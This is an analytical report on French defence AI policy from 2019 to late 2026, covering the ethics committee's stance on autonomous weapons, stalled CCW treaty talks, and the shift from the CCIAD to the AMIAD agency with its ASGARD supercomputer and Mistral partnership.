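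The sixth guideline matters most for autonomous weapons. Under it, the criteria for accepting automation depend on the circumstances, and commanders and their delegates should be able to adjust how far some functions are automated. With the wars in Ukraine and the Near East in mind, the committee argued that forces facing saturation attacks, an enemy's automated systems or high-intensity combat would react too slowly unless they could automate certain tasks.

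This can be read as a refinement, since the 2025 opinion follows on from the 2021 one and does not withdraw its rules. In 2021 the committee had already left it to the command to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context. A human still decides how much to automate, and the committee still reserves the acceptance of risk for humans. A fixed level of automation would also not work well for both a crowded city and a missile attack on a ship at sea.

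The committee's 2025 position can also be read as a loosening. In 2021 the committee responded to urgency by demanding explicit approval, whereas in 2025 it treated urgency as a reason to automate more. Its list of possible uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting", and it wanted research programmes to remain open, with no prohibitions. If an enemy's use of automation justifies more French automation, each army can push the other to automate further.

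The first reading is more accurate on paper because the 2021 limits remain, but the second may matter more in practice. France would expect saturation attacks and automated enemies in a major war, so the exceptional circumstances could become normal. The guideline sets no upper limit of its own, so any limit depends on whether commanders continue to apply the stricter 2021 rules.

### Diplomacy up to November 2026

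France introduced the subject of autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013. States have discussed it there since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group affirmed eleven guiding principles, with French support.

France has since moved away from the Task Force's opposition to a preventive ban. In July 2022 it joined Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a "two-tier" approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. France gave up little by changing its position, since it had already renounced the weapons in the first tier. The second tier closely matches the committee's approach to SALIA.

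In December 2023 France also voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views but imposed no prohibitions. A more ambitious draft resolution before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called for an international convention on lethal autonomous weapons systems, with at least a code of conduct in the meantime.

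The next chance for a treaty came at the CCW Review Conference in Geneva. According to Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, states had planned to spend 16 to 20 November 2026 discussing what could form the basis of a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiations. France was not among them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, adds that the seven wanted a binding treaty within a year and that most states at the conference favoured a mandate to negotiate one.

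Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), and the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. They are to "elaborate" a possible accord by consensus, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The campaign Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and other activists accused both the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language.

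The result is awkward for France because the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Willing states could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere without Russia's permission, but it would not bind Russia, and Parly had argued for the CCW because she wanted rules that every state accepted. That argument has weakened, because thirteen years after France raised the subject, the CCW has produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons.

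## How much was carried out, and why did a new strategy follow in 2024?

The ministry acted fastest on the commitments that needed little more than a formal decision. According to the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Innovation de défense bilan d'activités 2019*, the CCIAD started on 1 July 2019, two months before the report that proposed it became public. It had about ten members, as planned, and its director was Michaël Krajecki, a professor who joined the agency that month.

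The ministry soon signed research agreements as well. It reached one with INRIA, the national institute for computer science, in December 2019 and another with the national research agency (ANR) the same year. By May 2021 it also had partnerships with the CNRS, France's largest public research body, and the atomic energy commission (CEA). The partnerships covered subjects such as anti-submarine warfare and protecting connected devices against cyberattack, and the ministry also hoped to meet young AI researchers through them. It did not publish what they cost or how the armed forces benefited.

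### Recruits, money and ARTEMIS

Parly reported on overall progress in May 2021, in a speech at the Creil air base that the Ministry of Armed Forces published. She said the ministry had recruited 73 young AI specialists since 2019 and would have 200 by 2023. The Task Force had expected to need about 80 in 2020, so the ministry was slightly behind.

The ministry does not seem to have published a final count of the AI specialists it recruited. The existing AI teams it brought together in 2024 included about fifty experts, well short of the target of 200. This doesn't prove that recruitment failed, because the Task Force had wanted most of the specialists to be at the DGA, and many may have stayed there.

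Parly reported €102 million for AI in 2020 and more than €110 million for 2021, which fits the promised €100 million a year. But she gave the total for 2019-2025 as "more than half a billion euros", whereas the Task Force had put it at more than €700 million. Both figures can be true, though rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of about €200 million. She may have been using a narrower definition of AI.

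Figures for AI spending in other years are either missing or included in broader totals. The Agence de l'innovation de défense committed €890 million to innovation of all kinds in 2019 and divided it among fields such as aeronautics, naval technology and nuclear deterrence, but did not list AI separately. The seven-year total never had to be met either, because a new Military Planning Act replaced the old one in 2024, two years before it was due to end.

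ARTEMIS, the data platform, is the clearest case of delay. The Task Force had planned to put it into production in 2021. Its second phase began in May 2019 with work on a demonstrator for uses such as intelligence, aircraft maintenance and cyber threats. In May 2021, Parly described encouraging early results with data on soldiers' health, equipment fleets and shipping, but she said only that the ministry was ready to move towards preparing an industrial phase. Thales and Atos, two large French technology companies, were forming a joint venture, ATHEA, to take part in that phase. ARTEMIS was therefore very unlikely to be in production by the end of the year.

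The record on the smaller commitments is also mixed. Large defence companies received the first version of the guide to specifying AI systems in September 2019, and a second version, still a set of recommendations, had gone out by the time of the Creil speech. Small companies and laboratories accounted for nearly 35% of the ministry's AI investment in 2019 and 2020, according to Parly. She named the United Kingdom and the United States as countries with which France was starting joint research, but not Germany, which the 2019 plan had put in the innermost circle of partners.

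### What parliament found in 2024

In October 2024 the member of parliament Anne Le Hénanff examined military AI in an annual opinion for the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale. Baichère had written the edition from five years earlier. *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense* (Le Hénanff, 2024) described problems that the 2019 strategy had been meant to prevent.

She found that several services had started similar projects, some of which could duplicate ARTEMIS.IA, as the programme was by then called. The CCIAD had existed largely to prevent this, but it had few means beyond persuasion. The slow progress of ARTEMIS may have made things worse, since a service with an immediate need for software has a reason to build its own while it waits for a shared platform.

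Data was another problem. AI systems need large and varied training data, but French secrecy rules let people see classified information only if they need it for their work. The intelligence services were already developing AI on their own data, some of it extremely sensitive. Le Hénanff thought they would share it only with guarantees about who could access it. The "highway code" for data that the Task Force had proposed in 2019 had evidently not overcome their reluctance.

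She also had trouble tracking spending on AI. The budget for upstream studies is divided into broad objectives, and AI appears under several of them, so parliament cannot easily see the total.

Le Hénanff's last complaint was that promising innovations of all kinds still struggled to move from trial to wide use, even though the ministry had put real effort and money into this step. In AI, she linked the difficulty to the state being the only domestic buyer of many military products. If it orders too few, a young company has to find civilian customers or move abroad. She said some had gone to the United States.

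These findings deserve weight because Le Hénanff was a sympathetic critic who recommended that the committee approve the budget and praised the ministry's new AI agency. But she gave little detail. She did not name or count the duplicated projects, and she kept her description of the ministry's AI policy short to protect defence secrets. The ministry had also sent its written answers late.

### ChatGPT and the change of course

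By then the ministry had replaced the 2019 strategy. Le Hénanff attributed the decision to ChatGPT, which she said had struck the whole world like an electric shock. The ministry had already been developing AI, but she considered ChatGPT the origin of its new agency.

The technical reason seems fairly clear. The new strategy followed the approach behind ChatGPT, in which developers train a very large model, called a foundation model, on general material and can then adapt it to many tasks. The ministry would train foundation models on its own computers, specialise them with data from each military field and build them into weapons or information systems. This required far more computing power and people who could build a model themselves, neither of which a team that coordinated other people's projects could provide.

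The release of ChatGPT was slow to affect the budget. Parliament passed the Military Planning Act for 2024-2030 in the summer of 2023, more than six months after the release, but the document that sets out the act's priorities mentions AI only in passing. The ministry made AI a priority later, in its annual update to the programme.

A ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024 set out the new strategy. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence* (2024) gives its reference number, which includes "DR", a common French abbreviation for restricted distribution. The ministry does not seem to have published the text. It released a long public version of its plans in 2019, so outsiders can check the old strategy against its promises much more closely than the new one.

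In *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, delivered on 8 March, Lecornu (2024) publicly announced the creation of the Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD) to students at the École polytechnique, a military engineering school near Paris. He compared it to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle founded in 1945, which led to the French nuclear deterrent. He said the AMIAD would give France sovereign control of AI, without depending on other powers, and that France could become one of the three leading nations in the field.

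The comparison shows how much importance Lecornu attached to AI, but it is imperfect because France could develop nuclear weapons largely inside the state, whereas private companies lead in AI. Lecornu acknowledged this later in the speech, when he said that the agency would meet some needs alone but would also have to produce systems with industry.

### A team of ten and an agency of 300

The AMIAD took over the CCIAD's task on its creation in May 2024, but it is a very different kind of organisation.

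| | CCIAD, from 2019 | AMIAD, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | A committee under the head of the DGA | The minister, who chairs a committee on AI strategy |
| Staff | About ten | 105 in January 2025, with 300 planned for 2026 |
| Main work | Coordinating AI projects across the ministry | Building AI systems, as well as coordination and research |
| Authority | Mostly persuasion | Technical authority for defence AI, with the power to sign contracts |
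| Ministry's AI budget | About €100 million a year | Nearly €2 billion for AI and data over 2024-2030 |

The biggest change is that the ministry now builds some of its own AI. Rondepierre, the agency's director, explained why in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). For decades the ministry had tended to outsource such work, but he argued that an organisation is only competent in digital technology if it employs people who can make the products. Some military data also cannot leave the ministry, so its own staff have to work on it. He accepted that many of his recruits would later leave for private companies.

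The budgets are harder to compare because they cover different things. Spread evenly, the new €2 billion comes to about €285 million a year, nearly three times the earlier €100 million. But it also covers data, a move to cloud computing, a building and a supercomputer, whereas Parly described her €100 million as money for the "core" of AI. Spending on AI in the narrow sense has probably risen by less than the total, but the ministry has not published the breakdown needed to check this.

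The agency does not control most of the money either. Rondepierre said the ministry had chosen not to transfer the whole sum, which he put at €1.8 billion, and that many of the programmes stayed with the DGA. The AMIAD's operating budget for 2025 was around €2 million.

Much of the 2019 design survives in the new one. The AMIAD has a cell for defence AI called "coordination and coherence", almost the CCIAD's old name. The cell maintains a map of AI projects across the ministry. One of the agency's deputy directors meets the armed forces and the other branches every three months, much as the CCIAD was meant to work with its network of coordinators. INRIA, the CNRS and the CEA are still research partners. The agency may also certify AI products, as the Task Force had hoped.

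France has also kept to the older principle of working with allies. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) describes a centre planned for the summer of 2027, where several allied countries would develop and evaluate military AI and make their systems work together.

### How sovereign is the new AI?

ASGARD, the ministry's classified supercomputer, was a test of the Task Force's idea of a sovereign core. Le Hénanff said the ministry wanted models without the restrictions built into civilian ones, and wanted to train them on classified material such as radar images and sonar tracks. Le Hénanff's other reasons for building ASGARD were the ministry's worries that other people's models might contain hidden backdoors and that foreign developers might one day stop releasing theirs openly.

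The ministère des Armées (2024) announced on 24 October 2024 that it had given the contract for ASGARD to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, and Orange, a French telecoms group. It called ASGARD the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. The machine would be housed in a fort at Suresnes, outside Paris, with no connection to the internet, and only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it.

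Six days later, Aurélien Saintoul, a member of parliament from the left-wing party La France insoumise, criticised the decision to exclude Atos, the French company that was also a partner in ATHEA. The government presented the decision as technical, but Saintoul found it incomprehensible, especially from a government that claimed to want to save the financially troubled company.

The precautions at Suresnes address one part of the sovereignty problem by making it much harder for a foreign supplier to read French secrets, but they don't guarantee spare parts or give a French company the experience to build the next machine. An Atos computer would probably have used American chips too, because American companies dominate that market, so France would still have been partly dependent on them. Saintoul's argument is therefore stronger on industrial policy than on secrecy. The ministry seems to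 have seen the problem, since it announced a plan for research and innovation in AI supercomputers at the same time, led by the DGA.

It had expected ASGARD to be fully operational by the end of 2025. According to the ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), a note to journalists, the computer was being used to train models on classified data by June 2026, so any delay was short.

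The ministry turned to Mistral AI for the models themselves. Rondepierre told parliament that he saw no reason to develop a product in-house if a company offered the right quality at the right price and time. Mistral was French and had an international reputation, and it would gain experience with unusual material such as satellite images. The ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025) gives 4 March 2025 as the planned date for signing a memorandum, and a framework agreement followed in December.

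The partnership has since spread well beyond office work. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists its uses as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, an experimental combat unit that will eventually have 75 drones and ground robots. When the ministry invited journalists to see Pendragon in June 2026, the programme included automated identification and firing.

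Mistral fits the 2019 idea of a sovereign core better than ASGARD does, because France can regulate a company on its own territory. Relying on Mistral also concentrates risk, because several military projects would suffer at once if the company fell behind foreign rivals or came under foreign ownership. Rondepierre did not want to turn Mistral into a defence contractor, because he thought this would distract it from its main business. That is sensible, but it means the ministry's needs will never come first for the company.

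On 19 June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest. EU law normally requires governments to open large contracts to competition but allows exceptions to protect such interests. According to the ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the decision would allow the ministry to buy from new companies sooner, in some cases within weeks instead of months. The designation covers AI in systems that make it possible to use or suppress force. Vautrin put defence AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

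The ministry aimed to be sovereign in designing and using its systems and to control the dependencies it accepted. This is more modest than Lecornu's 2024 promise that France would not depend on other powers, and closer to the Task Force's idea of choosing which layers of technology to control. It is also more realistic for a country whose main military AI computer comes from an American company. The exception reduces competition, so the ministry has fewer ways to tell whether it is paying too much.

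Much remains to be done on command software. In 2018 Villani was troubled by French reliance on Palantir. On 29 September 2026 the French authorities showed the press Arcadia, AI-assisted command software intended as an answer to Palantir's Maven. It will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026) in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. The first of the Task Force's four principles was the freedom of action of French forces, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* treats technological dependence on the United States as a central issue for that freedom.

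### Has the AMIAD cured the faults?

The agency has made the most visible progress in bringing AI into wide use. The ministère des Armées (2025) opened a generative AI platform to all its civilian and military staff at the start of 2025. The agency and the army had also worked on an anti-drone gun that helps the soldier aim, which the army had shown at an exercise. But an office assistant is much easier to roll out across a ministry than software inside a weapon.

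Adding AI to weapons remains difficult, partly because of how the ministry buys them. In November 2026 the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to require open systems, to which the ministry could add AI from start-ups or from the AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Existing contracts therefore probably did not make such additions easy. The Task Force had called in 2019 for new equipment to leave room for AI upgrades.

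The ministry now has a better view of its own projects. Its *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, a document for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, reports more than 400 uses of AI, from simple ideas to systems already in service. An inventory helps the AMIAD find duplicates, but someone still has to cancel them. Le Hénanff wanted the agency to have strong powers, yet she also said it would not dictate to the other services. She counted at least five other bodies working in the same field, and companies had told her this worried them. Rondepierre admitted that he sometimes met reluctance over programmes he did not run.

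ASGARD removes a technical obstacle to sharing data because it can process everything from unprotected files to secrets that only French nationals may see, but the data's owners still have to agree to hand it over. Access to tools could also require negotiation. In January 2025, Rondepierre wanted to train software for air combat, which requires a simulator where a program can play against itself many times. He was still working with the air force to get its simulators for the agency and could not say when an aircraft might fly with the trained software.

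There is little sign that the money has become easier to trace. Within four months, parliament heard three different totals for 2024-2030: "nearly" €2 billion from Le Hénanff, €1.8 billion from Rondepierre and "more than" €2 billion from the chair of the defence committee. Much of the money is in the DGA's ordinary weapons programmes, so the AMIAD's accounts would not show how much the ministry spends on AI even if the agency published them in full.

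The ministry said in October 2024 that the agency was about to welcome its hundredth engineer, ahead of schedule. In January 2025 it had 105 staff, with 200 planned for that year. AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*, from an association of former members of the French special services, repeats the target of 300 by the end of 2026 but gives no current headcount.
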